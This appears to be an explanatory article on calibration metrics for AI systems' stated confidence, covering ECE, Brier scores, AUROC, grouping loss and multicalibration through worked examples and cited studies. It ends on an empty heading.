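# Aggregate calibration scores and the trustworthiness of an AI system's stated confidence

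## What a calibration score measures

A language model can indicate how likely its answer to a question is to be correct. Calibration is how well that indication matches the results. A system is well calibrated if about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct, about 90% of those it gives with 90% confidence, and so on. Researchers usually summarize calibration in one number, most often the expected calibration error (ECE), where 0 is perfect. Whether a low ECE justifies trusting the confidence attached to each answer depends on how the ECE is calculated.

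### Three sources of confidence

An evaluator needs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. The judgment usually comes from the test's answer key. Confidence is harder to determine, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists at least three possible sources for it.

Token probability is the most direct measure of a model's confidence. A model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can use the probability of the letter the model chose. For a longer answer, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Each factor below 1 shrinks the product, so long answers get low probabilities, and evaluators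 often correct for this by taking the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give a confidence of about 0.65 without the correction and about 0.87 with it.

Verbalized confidence is a number, such as "80%", that the model writes when asked how confident it is. Evaluators can ask for it on almost any task, and for models trained to follow instructions it is sometimes better calibrated than the token probabilities. But it changes with the wording of the request.

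A model may also hedge, voice doubt or refuse to answer. Readers take these behaviours as signs of how sure it is, but none has a numerical value until a researcher assigns one. Stated numbers, hedging words and refusals together make up the system's expressed uncertainty, which is the only indication of its confidence that most users see.

A model's token probabilities and verbalized confidence can indicate different levels of confidence in the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated verbalized confidence. The reverse is also possible. A calibration score therefore describes a model and one method of measuring its confidence, and is hard to interpret if the method isn't reported.

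### Expected calibration error, worked through

Formally, a system is calibrated if, for every confidence p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p.

The formula follows *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which popularised the subject for modern networks. The formula applies to a population of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.8 was the correct confidence for it.

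In practice few answers share exactly the same confidence, so evaluators sort them into bins, for example everything above 0.8 and up to 0.9. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to the answers in it:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Take 100 answers, 40 of them at confidence 0.6 and 60 at 0.9:

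| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. The system is underconfident at 0.6, where its accuracy is higher than its confidence, and overconfident at 0.9, where its accuracy is lower. The two errors add up because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap. In a cruder comparison of average confidence (0.78) with overall accuracy (0.74) across all 100 answers, the errors partly cancel, leaving a difference of only 0.04.

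A reliability diagram plots accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis, with one point or bar per bin. A perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the point for 0.6 is slightly above the diagonal (underconfidence) and the point for 0.9 is further below it (overconfidence). ECE is the average vertical distance to the diagonal, weighted by bin size. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show bin sizes, so a large gap may be based on very few answers. They print a histogram of confidences alongside it.

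For questions with several possible answers, ECE in this form uses only the confidence in the answer given. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of two image classifiers that assign the same confidence to "no creature" but split the remaining probability differently between a person and an animal. ECE treats the two outputs as identical, though the designer of a self-driving car might want to distinguish them.

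### Other scores for the same answers

Some related metrics keep ECE's bins but combine the gaps differently. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 0.10. The root-mean-square version squares each gap, averages the squares with the same weights and takes the root, which gives √(0.4 × 0.05² + 0.6 × 0.10²), or about 0.084. Squaring makes one large gap count more than several small ones. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) recommends squared gaps over absolute ones, partly because its rankings of recalibration methods then agreed better across variants of the metric.

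The Brier score uses no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The 100 answers in the example average 0.194. As Nixon and colleagues point out, calibration error is only one component of this score. In the example, the score splits into 0.007 and 0.187. The 0.007 is the average squared gap, which appeared under the root above. The 0.187 is what would remain if the system corrected its confidences to 0.65 and 0.80. It shrinks only if the system sorts its answers better, so that some groups are nearly all right and others nearly all wrong. A low Brier score therefore requires both calibration and sorting, and the total alone doesn't show which of them is lacking.

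The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. Suppose an answer has probability q of being correct and the system reports p. Its expected score, where lower is better, is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The report has no effect on the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. If q is 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, while an overconfident report of 1.0 has an expected score of 0.30. The negative log-likelihood, a standard training objective for neural networks, is also proper, but Nixon and colleagues observe that training on it often fails to produce calibrated models.

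AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 74 correct answers and 26 wrong ones, which makes 1,924 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 672 pairs and ties with the wrong one in 940. The AUROC is therefore (672 + 470) / 1,924, or about 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected if confidence carried no information about which answers are right.

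AUROC uses only the order of the confidences. If the system had used 0.1 and 0.2 in place of 0.6 and 0.9, its AUROC would still be 0.59, but its calibration would be very poor. In *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht report that one of their classifiers separated two classes of simulated data perfectly (an AUROC of 1.00) but had an ECE of 0.14. A simple correction of its probabilities cut the ECE to 0.01 without changing the AUROC.

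### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Many of these tools come from weather forecasting. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) he proposed a score meant to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by announcing whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. His score ran from 0 to 2 because he added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it is twice the version above. In his example, ten forecasts scored 0.19, while forecasting the observed rain frequency of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

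Brier also grouped 85 forecasts by their stated probability and compared the probabilities in each group with how often it rained, much as ECE does. He thought the usefulness of the forecasts depended both on how closely the two matched and on how often the forecaster gave probabilities near 0 or 1.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defined calibration through long-run proportions and remarked that a forecaster who always announced the long-run frequency of rain would pass the test. DeGroot and Fienberg (1982), in *The Comparison and Evaluation of Forecasters*, considered how to rank forecasters who all pass, and DeGroot (1987) restated their answer in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*. In his account, well-calibrated forecasters range from a perfect one, who announces only 0 or 1 and is always right, to a "useless" one, who repeats the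 probability the listener started with.

DeGroot calls the ordering between these extremes refinement. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if adding random noise to A's forecasts could reproduce the statistical pattern of B's. Anyone who can consult only one of them should then choose A, whatever decision they face. Some pairs of forecasters cannot be compared in this way, although a proper scoring rule can rank every pair.

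ECE is much newer. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced it in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, using ten bins, for programs that sort cases into two classes. Researchers usually cite the Bayesian binning paper published a year later. Guo and colleagues then applied ECE to deep networks and found many of them overconfident. On a standard collection of small images, a five-layer network of a 1990s design had average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Greater depth and width were associated with worse calibration in these experiments, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown the cause. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer image models were both accurate and well calibrated, so the earlier result should not be treated as a general rule about neural networks.

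### What people take a low score to mean

If a developer reports a low ECE for a language model, a user will naturally take this to mean "when this system says 90%, I can rely on this answer at 90%". That interpretation combines four claims, and the score supports some much better than others.

The most modest claim about a system's stated confidence is that it is accurate on average, so about 90% of the answers given at about 90% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) comes closest to testing this. But a system can have a low ECE despite a large error in a small confidence bin, because ECE weights each bin by its share of the answers. If only 2% of a system's answers carry 90% confidence and half of those are wrong, they add 0.008 to the ECE.

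The user also has a particular question in mind, such as the dose of a drug, and assumes that the average holds for questions of that kind. This requires much more than calibration on average. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent must expect his average forecast to match the observed frequency on any long series of days picked using what he knew beforehand. A forecaster who treats each day as independent of the last and settles on the overall frequency of rain passes the ordinary calibration test. But if wet days cluster, he fails when someone checks only the days that follow a wet one.

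Relying on a 90% answer more than on a 60% answer makes sense only if the model tends to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and it is easy to confuse with calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who want every benchmark to report a calibration score, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. They prefer the one whose confidence is lower on its wrong answers, and they credit this to calibration when it is discrimination. By the definition they go on to give, a model that attaches 0.9 to every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence can't help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

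Finally, users see only the text, so they assume that its wording expresses the confidence the evaluator scored. If the ECE came from token probabilities, it measures the calibration of numbers that most users never see. A model could write "certainly" before an answer with a probability of 0.6 and before one with a probability of 0.95 without affecting its ECE.

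## How opposite errors cancel inside a good score

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and states 70% confidence in every answer. Half the questions are about history, and the model gets 90% of those right. The other half are about drug dosages, and it gets 50% of those right. That makes 450 + 250 = 700 correct answers. Every answer falls in the same bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Yet the model's confidence is 20 points too low on the history questions and 20 points too high on the dosage questions.

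The absolute values in the ECE formula keep errors in different bins from cancelling. But each gap is computed from averages over a whole bin, so opposite errors inside the bin cancel before the absolute value is taken. A single confidence of 70% keeps the arithmetic short, but the same cancellation can happen in every bin of a system whose confidence varies.

The errors don't have to be equally large to cancel. Suppose a system makes ten statements with 90% confidence each, and nine are clearly true and one is clearly false. Its accuracy is 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence is 10 points too low on each of the nine true statements and 90 points too high on the false one, so the errors add up to zero. A user who asked only about the false statement would get a badly misleading confidence figure.

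### The error that calibration leaves out

Let f(x) be the system's confidence on question x, and let η(x) (the Greek letter eta) be the true rate at which it is right on questions like x. Let C be the average of η over all answers that share the same confidence. Calibration requires only that C equals f. The expected squared error of the confidence, measured against the true rate, has two parts:

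E[(f − η)²] = E[(f − C)²] + E[(C − η)²]

Expanding the square would normally leave a third term, the product of f − C and C − η. It vanishes because f − C is the same for all answers that share a confidence, and C − η averages to zero over those answers.

E[(f − C)²] is the calibration loss, which is like ECE but averages squared gaps instead of absolute ones. E[(C − η)²] is the variance of the true rate among answers with the same confidence. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls it the grouping loss, a term from earlier work by Kull and Flach. In the history and dosage example, the calibration loss is 0 and the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04. For the ten statements, the grouping loss is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

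High accuracy doesn't rule out grouping loss either. Suppose a classifier predicts that a patient has a disease whenever its probability exceeds 0.5, and patients with true risks of 0.55 and 0.85 all receive 0.7. If there are equally many of each, the classifier is calibrated, and it makes the best possible decision for every patient because both true risks are also above 0.5. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that a classifier can have perfect calibration and optimal accuracy even though every probability it gives is wrong.

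The Brier score includes the grouping loss but adds it to the irreducible loss, which is the average of η(1 − η), the randomness that would remain even if every confidence equalled the true rate. In the history and dosage example, the Brier score of 0.21 is the sum of a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.04 and an irreducible loss of 0.17. Suppose a second model also gives 0.7 to 1,000 answers, but its true rate is 0.7 on both subjects. Its ECE is also 0 and its Brier score is also 0.21, all of it irreducible. Neither score can therefore distinguish the first model, whose confidence is wrong on both subjects, from the second, whose confidence matches the true rate on both.

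If the first model had given 0.9 to its history answers and 0.5 to its dosage answers, its ECE would still be 0, but its Brier score would improve to 0.17. Proper scoring rules are therefore useful for choosing between sets of probabilities for the same answers, but less useful for deciding whether the better set is good enough. As Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out, a Brier score of 0.15 could come from ideal probabilities on a hard problem or from poor ones on an easy problem.

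### What it means for one confidence to be wrong

A single outcome can't show whether a confidence of 0.7 was correct. Calling the confidence on one dosage answer "wrong" means comparing it with the rate of correct answers on similar questions, and someone has to decide which questions count as similar.

Suppose we describe each question by how common the drug is, as well as by its subject. The model is right on 80% of dosage questions about common drugs and 20% of those about rare ones, with equal numbers of each, so its accuracy on dosage questions is still 50%. A confidence of 0.7 on a common drug is 20 points too high compared with its accuracy on all dosage questions, but 10 points too low compared with its accuracy on those about common drugs. Whether the same answer counts as overconfident or underconfident therefore depends on how the question is described.

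A more detailed description moves loss from the irreducible part to the grouping part:

| What the description includes | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the confidence | 0 | 0.21 |
| The subject | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| The subject and how common the drug is | 0.085 | 0.125 |
| The exact question | 0.21 | 0 |

The last row assumes a model that always gives the same answer to the same question. Its true rate of correct answers on any single question is then 0 or 1, so any confidence in between counts as an error. Requiring individually correct confidence would therefore require the model to be certain and never mistaken, which is not a standard for expressing uncertainty.

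"Individually miscalibrated" therefore means "miscalibrated relative to some description". The criticism is strong when the description uses information that was available beforehand and greatly affects accuracy, as the subject does here, and weak when the description could only have come from the answer key.

In practice, the exact same question rarely comes up twice, so an evaluator usually sees one outcome per question and can't recover η from it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that guarantees for individual cases are impossible in general, and that researchers have turned to guarantees for groups.

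### Evidence from conventional classifiers

Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on grouping loss. They use a decision tree to divide the cases in one confidence bin into regions, based on the network's internal representation of each input. They choose the regions on one part of the data and measure accuracy on another. If a bin at 0.7 splits into a region with 60% accuracy and one with 80%, the variance between the two is a lower bound because it leaves out variation inside each region. They also subtract the differences that chance would produce in small regions and those that arise because a bin groups together slightly different confidences.

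Most of the 15 image classifiers tested with this method had substantial grouping loss on a collection of paintings, toys, origami and other unusual renderings of familiar objects. One of them, ConvNeXt, remained strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another even after a correction had made it calibrated overall. On the ordinary photographs of the standard test set, the classifiers showed little or no grouping loss. A language model that sorted questions by topic behaved similarly, with grouping loss on five topics absent from its training and no sign of it on the five it had trained on. A low score can therefore be more informative on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones, at least for these models.

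An evaluator who already suspects that calibration varies with a particular variable can use a simpler check. In *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Kelly and Smyth (2022) group cases by a variable such as age instead of by confidence, then compare average confidence with accuracy in each group. They call the weighted average gap the variable-based calibration error. In their main example, a neural network that predicted cardiovascular disease from patient records had an ECE of 0.74% on 15,000 test cases. Its confidence was at least five points too low for some younger patients and significantly too high for older ones. Its variable-based calibration error for age was 2.04%, nearly three times the ECE but still modest.

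Much larger discrepancies are possible. Kelly and Smyth prove that a two-class classifier can have an ECE of 0 and a variable-based error of 0.25. This happens, for example, when its confidence is always 0.75 but it is right every time for one half of the population and half of the time for the other. They also prove that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated by age and badly calibrated by confidence.

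They also show that the two measures must agree if a model is overconfident at every level of confidence and at every age. There are then no opposite errors to cancel, so both measures equal the same average gap. This was true of their network for predicting income from census records, where both errors were 20.67%. After a standard correction that adjusts confidence without looking at age, the ECE fell to 1.65%, but the error by age was still 9.59%. The correction had removed the overconfidence shared by all ages and left errors in opposite directions at different ages. ECE is therefore good at detecting one-sided overconfidence, but less reliable at detecting the errors that remain after that overconfidence is corrected.

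### Searching for hidden regions in language models

Age is an obvious variable to check in medical records. For a language model that answers questions on everything, the groups that matter may have no obvious name. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, try to find them from the data. They define a miscalibration field, a function that assigns to each input the difference between the true rate and the confidence:

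δ(x) = η(x) − f(x)

A positive value means underconfidence and a negative value overconfidence. In the opening example δ is +0.2 on history and −0.2 on dosage.

An answer's residual is its outcome minus its confidence. At a confidence of 0.7, a right answer has a residual of 0.3 and a wrong one −0.7. We can learn very little from one residual, but history residuals average 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.2, and dosage residuals average −0.2. The method estimates δ at a question by averaging the residuals of neighbouring questions, giving closer ones more weight.

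The estimate then depends on which questions count as neighbours. If each neighbourhood mixes history and dosage questions evenly, the residuals average to zero, which hides the opposite errors. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore train a small network to rearrange the language model's internal representations of the questions so that the neighbourhood averages are as far from zero as possible. A neighbourhood of one question could have an average far from zero just because of noise in a single outcome, so they penalize neighbourhoods with too few examples. In an artificial dataset with three clusters, where opposite errors made the overall reliability diagram look nearly perfect, the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one.

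They then studied 12 language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, for a total of 48 model-dataset pairs. Three datasets consist of multiple-choice exam questions, one of them medical. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model predicts which of two responses a person preferred. For each pair, they used the estimated field to pick out an overconfident and an underconfident slice of the test data, leaving out examples where the estimate was within 0.05 of zero. They then subtracted the calibration error of the whole test set from that of the worse slice, using a version of ECE that smooths over confidence instead of binning it.

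In 18 of the 48 pairs, the difference was at least 0.06. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that the worst slice in those pairs contained 41% of the test examples on average, but the sizes they list for each pair average only about 26%, so the exact figure is in doubt. Most of the slices are still too large to dismiss as rare cases. An exception is the smallest Gemma model on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder exam questions, where a difference of 0.11 comes from a slice containing 0.7% of the test data, or about eight questions.

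A search for the worst slice will usually find a bad one, even in noise. To check for this, they shuffled the outcomes used in training and repeated the whole search 20 times for each of six pairs. The real difference was larger than the average shuffled difference for all six. But for one pair the shuffled searches averaged 0.063, against a real difference of 0.135, so chance alone can produce a difference of about 0.06. They chose these six pairs because each had already shown moderate or high variation. The check supports the claim that hidden regions exist in some models, but gives less support to the count of 18.

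They also used the field to correct the confidences, raising them where δ was positive and lowering them where it was negative. This reduced calibration error in both kinds of slice, on average across the models, without harming the examples that were already well calibrated. Methods that use only the confidence, such as temperature scaling, improved the overall score but were less consistent within the slices. In the opening example, a method given only the confidence of 0.7 must change every answer by the same amount, so it can't raise history to 0.9 and also lower dosage to 0.5.

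All 12 models were base models, which are language models pretrained on text and not trained further. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose them partly because their confidences spread over a wider range. Most people use models with further training, and the size of the effect in those models is an open question. The method also requires outcomes with two values, which excludes long answers that are partly right. Seven of the 18 pairs come from HH-RLHF, where the outcome is a person's preference rather than the correctness of an answer.

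### One bad case among many good ones

Pooling can also hide an error by diluting it, without much cancellation. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, examined a program that monitors AI agents as they attempt software repairs and stops a run early once it is at least 95% confident of success or failure. The confidence is the program's, not the agents'. Cao trained the program on nine agents at a time and tested it on the tenth.

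Across all ten agents, average confidence in success exceeded the actual success rate by only 0.017, after an adjustment for differences in how often the agents succeed overall. For the agent based on gpt-5-mini, the gap was 0.142. It was larger before the adjustment. The program was about 97% confident on average in the 235 runs it stopped as successes, but only 78% of them succeeded. The adjustment uses the tested agent's actual results, so it helps explain the gap, but nobody could apply it in advance. Predictions of failure had a pooled gap of 0.042, with gaps above 0.10 for two Claude agents.

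These were exceptions. Cao also scored pairs of unfamiliar agents with the same program and compared their gaps. The median difference was 0.018 for predictions of success and 0.039 for predictions of failure, both below the 0.05 threshold Cao had set in advance for a widespread problem. Two of the large gaps, gpt-5-mini's and one of the Claude agents', persisted through repeated checks, but a second benchmark did not establish the same pattern. The pooled figure was a fair summary for most agents but a poor one for gpt-5-mini, and a developer using it could not have known this from the pooled figure alone.

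### Groups that make correct confidence look wrong

Splitting the data can also make a calibrated system look miscalibrated. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, each with a 0.7 chance of being correct, and states a confidence of 0.7 for each. About 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Among the wrong answers, accuracy is 0, so the system looks overconfident by 70 percentage points. Among the right answers, accuracy is 1, so it looks underconfident by 30. These gaps appear only because the evaluator sorted the answers by outcome.

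Comparing confidence on right and wrong answers, as AUROC does, tests discrimination, not calibration. In a calibration test, group membership must depend only on what someone could know before learning the outcome. Dawid's theorem about coherent forecasters has the same condition, covering only days picked using prior knowledge. The complaint about the false statement among the ten from earlier is fair because it meets this condition. The statement was *clearly* false, so a competent reader could have set it apart without an answer key. If the ten had been forecasts, each with a real 90% chance of coming true, one failure would be no evidence against any of them.

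A less obvious form of the problem arises when evaluators group items by the property the system is trying to detect. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half harmful and half benign. Each model decided whether to flag an item, and its confidence was the probability it gave to that decision. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.368 overall, but 0.730 on benign items and 0.030 on harmful ones, where Hu calls it "near-perfectly calibrated". OLMo-2-7B showed the reverse pattern, with an ECE of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones.

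Once a moderator has decided whether to flag an item, the item's true class determines whether the decision was right, so every flag on a harmful item is correct and every flag on a benign item is a mistake. Llama flagged 84.8% of benign items and missed 7.7% of harmful ones. On 1,000 items of each class, that means 923 correct flags and 848 false ones, so a flag is right 52% of the time. The remaining 152 benign and 77 harmful items go unflagged, so a decision not to flag is right 66% of the time. A moderator that made the same decisions as Llama, but reported a confidence of 0.52 with every flag and 0.66 with every decision not to flag, would have an ECE of 0.

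Now look only at the harmful items. The 923 flagged ones are all correct decisions at a confidence of 0.52, a gap of 0.48. The other 77 are all mistakes at a confidence of 0.66, a gap of 0.66. The weighted average is 0.49, and the same calculation on benign items also gives 0.49. Repeating the exercise with OLMo's error rates completes the table:

| Moderator | ECE overall | Harmful items | Benign items |
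|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as measured | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |
| Same decisions, calibrated confidence | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| OLMo-2-7B, as measured | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Same decisions, calibrated confidence | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

A perfectly calibrated version of OLMo would look worse on both classes than the real, overconfident one, so splitting the results by true class can't show on which items a moderator is well calibrated. Llama gets 0.030 because its confidence is around 0.9 on nearly everything, which happens to be close to the 92% of harmful items it flags. A person who sees one of its flags doesn't know the item's true class, and those flags are right about half the time.

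The overall ECE of 0.368 is enough to establish that Llama is overconfident. Hu also reports false-alarm and miss rates, which show which way each model errs. They matter here because OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking but missed 54% of harmful items. To look for hidden miscalibration in these data, an evaluator could split them by source benchmark, topic, or the moderator's own decision, since none of these requires the true label.

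### Requiring calibration within groups

If errors cancel between groups, a natural response is to demand calibration within each group. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum developed this idea in *Multicalibration* (2018). A system is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, for every group g in the collection and every confidence p, approximately

P(answer is correct | confidence = p and x is in g) = p.

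Ordinary calibration is the special case in which the only group is the whole population. The groups may overlap, so one question can count towards "medicine", "questions with numbers in them" and "questions in Spanish", and its confidence has to fit the system's accuracy in all three. In the opening example, including history and dosage among the groups rules out a confidence of 0.7 for both.

The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection, which somebody must specify in advance, either by listing them or by choosing a class of rules for sorting inputs. The original aim was to cover every subgroup that a computer could identify efficiently. But a system that is multicalibrated by subject may still be off by 30 points on rare drugs and by 30 points in the other direction on common ones.

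Kobalczyk and van der Schaar present their search as a complement for cases where nobody knows the right groups. For one model on MMLU-Pro, the overconfident and underconfident regions each contained a mix of subjects, so a check by subject alone could have missed them. But their search has no comparable guarantee, and it needs enough labelled examples from the regions where the model fails.

Finer groups also need more data. In a group of 25 answers given at a confidence of 0.7, the observed accuracy has a standard error of about 9 points, so even a true gap of 20 points is only about two standard errors from zero. An evaluator who checks hundreds of groups of that size will find some large gaps by chance.

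### When the average is enough

There is a good argument that cancellation often does no harm. Suppose a company handles many answers from the population in the opening example and sees only their stated confidence. It can have a person check an answer at a cost of 1, or let it through and pay 4 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.7, the expected cost of letting an answer through is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the company should check it. If it let all 1,000 answers through, it would pay for 300 errors, as the confidence implied.

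This holds for any choice of action, not only checking. Suppose an action leads to a loss of a if the answer is right and b if it is wrong. Among answers with the same confidence, the average loss is C × a + (1 − C) × b, where C is again the average true rate. Variation in the true rate around C doesn't change this average, because the expected loss is linear in the true rate. If the system is calibrated, C equals the confidence, and a decision-maker who knows nothing else can't do better than to act on it. The same is true of a person who receives one answer picked at random from the population and knows nothing else about it.

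The argument holds only if the decision-maker has no other useful information. If the company can also see each answer's subject and knows the model's record on that subject, it should let the history answers through at an expected cost of 0.4 each and check the dosage answers at a cost of 1 each. This lowers the total cost of 1,000 answers from 1,000 to 700. The company could not have made this saving from the confidence of 0.7 alone, which was correct as an average but left out the difference between subjects.

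For the errors to cancel, the mix of questions must also match the test. A hospital that asks only about dosages will get 500 errors in 1,000 answers, when the model's stated confidence implied 300. The same applies to an individual pharmacist, whose questions all come from the half on which the model does badly.

Errors must also do about the same amount of harm in every subject. Suppose a wrong history answer does 1 unit of harm and a wrong dosage does 10. A planner who assumes that errors are spread evenly over the two subjects would expect 150 of each, for a total harm of 1,650. In fact 250 of the 300 errors concern dosages, so the total is 2,550, even though the number of errors matches the stated confidence exactly.

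## Why uninformative confidence can score perfectly

A system that gives every answer the same confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 if that confidence equals its base rate, which is its overall accuracy on the set of questions. But the stated confidence can't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. The model that always said 70% and Dawid's forecaster who always announced the long-run frequency of rain both stated a base rate in this way.

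To score well with uninformative confidence, a system needs a good estimate of its base rate. *Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested a program that answered questions by searching Wikipedia and extracting a phrase from a passage it found. Its baseline gave every test answer the same confidence, equal to the program's accuracy on a separate set of questions. On test questions from the same collection, the program was right 35.2% of the time and the baseline had an ECE of 0.020. On a different collection, accuracy fell to 24.5% and the baseline's ECE rose to 0.113. In both cases the baseline had a lower ECE than all nine alternatives, some of which used detailed information about each answer.

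### Three systems that give the same answers

Take the 1,000 questions about history and drug dosages again, with 90% accuracy on history and 50% on dosages. Systems A, B and C all give the same answers and differ only in their stated confidence:

| System | Confidence on history | Confidence on dosages | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
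| C | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.175 | 0.74 |

System A's stated confidence is always its overall accuracy, while System B's is its accuracy on the subject in question. System C separates the two subjects as well as B does, but its confidence is 7 points too high on both.

The AUROC figures come from comparing each of the 700 correct answers with each of the 300 wrong ones, which makes 210,000 pairs, with ties counted as half. For B and C, the correct answer has higher confidence in 112,500 pairs and ties in 85,000, so the AUROC is (112,500 + 42,500) / 210,000, or about 0.74. For A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

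A and B have the same ECE, and C has a worse one. Yet a user learns more from C than from A. With the same costs as before (1 to check an answer, 4 for letting a wrong one through), a company that relies on A checks every answer and pays 1,000. If it relies on C, it checks only the dosages and pays 700, the same as with B.

C's overconfidence can still do harm. If a wrong answer costs 20, C's confidence of 0.97 implies an expected cost of 0.6 for each unchecked history answer, so the company doesn't check them. The real expected cost is 2 per answer, and the company's total comes to 1,500. With A or B, the company would check everything and pay 1,000. So C is better than A for some decisions and worse for others, as long as the company takes C's numbers at face value.

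But the company can turn C into B by subtracting 0.07 from every confidence. No such adjustment can turn A into B, because A gives the same confidence for both subjects. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert say that, for weather forecasts in general, statistical correction can in principle always fix a mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, but it can't improve how well the forecasts separate different cases.

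### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score ranks the three systems B, C, A. The reason becomes clear when we split the score into parts. By the same algebra that showed the score to be proper, a group of answers with confidence p and accuracy a has an average score of

(p − a)² + a(1 − a).

Now average over all groups, giving group k a weight wₖ equal to its share of the answers. The first part becomes the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second part is the average of aₖ(1 − aₖ), which we can rewrite using the base rate ā. Because the weighted average of the aₖ is ā, the weighted average of their squares is ā² plus their variance. Therefore

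Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā).

This is Murphy's decomposition, from *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Its terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty, and the score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. The name "reliability" is confusing, since a lower value is better. Resolution is the variance of accuracy between groups, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for all three systems:

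| System | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.0049 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.1749 |

B's resolution is 0.2² = 0.04, because its two groups are each 20 points from the base rate of 70%. The same 0.04 appears as grouping loss in A, which gives one confidence for both subjects. C has the same resolution as B, but its overconfidence adds 0.07² = 0.0049 to its Brier score. Even if C's stated confidences were 1.0 and 0.7, its Brier score would be 0.195, still better than A's.

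ECE corresponds to only the reliability term of the Brier score, with absolute gaps in place of squared ones. It doesn't measure resolution, so a system with no resolution can still reach the minimum of 0. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives an extreme example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Another announces 50% every day. Both have a calibration error of 0, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a Brier score of 0.25.

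*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that proper scoring rules in general, not just the Brier score, split into terms for reliability and resolution. It also shows that a better-informed forecaster, in a sense close to DeGroot and Fienberg's, does better on the resolution term.

### When honest confidence scores worse

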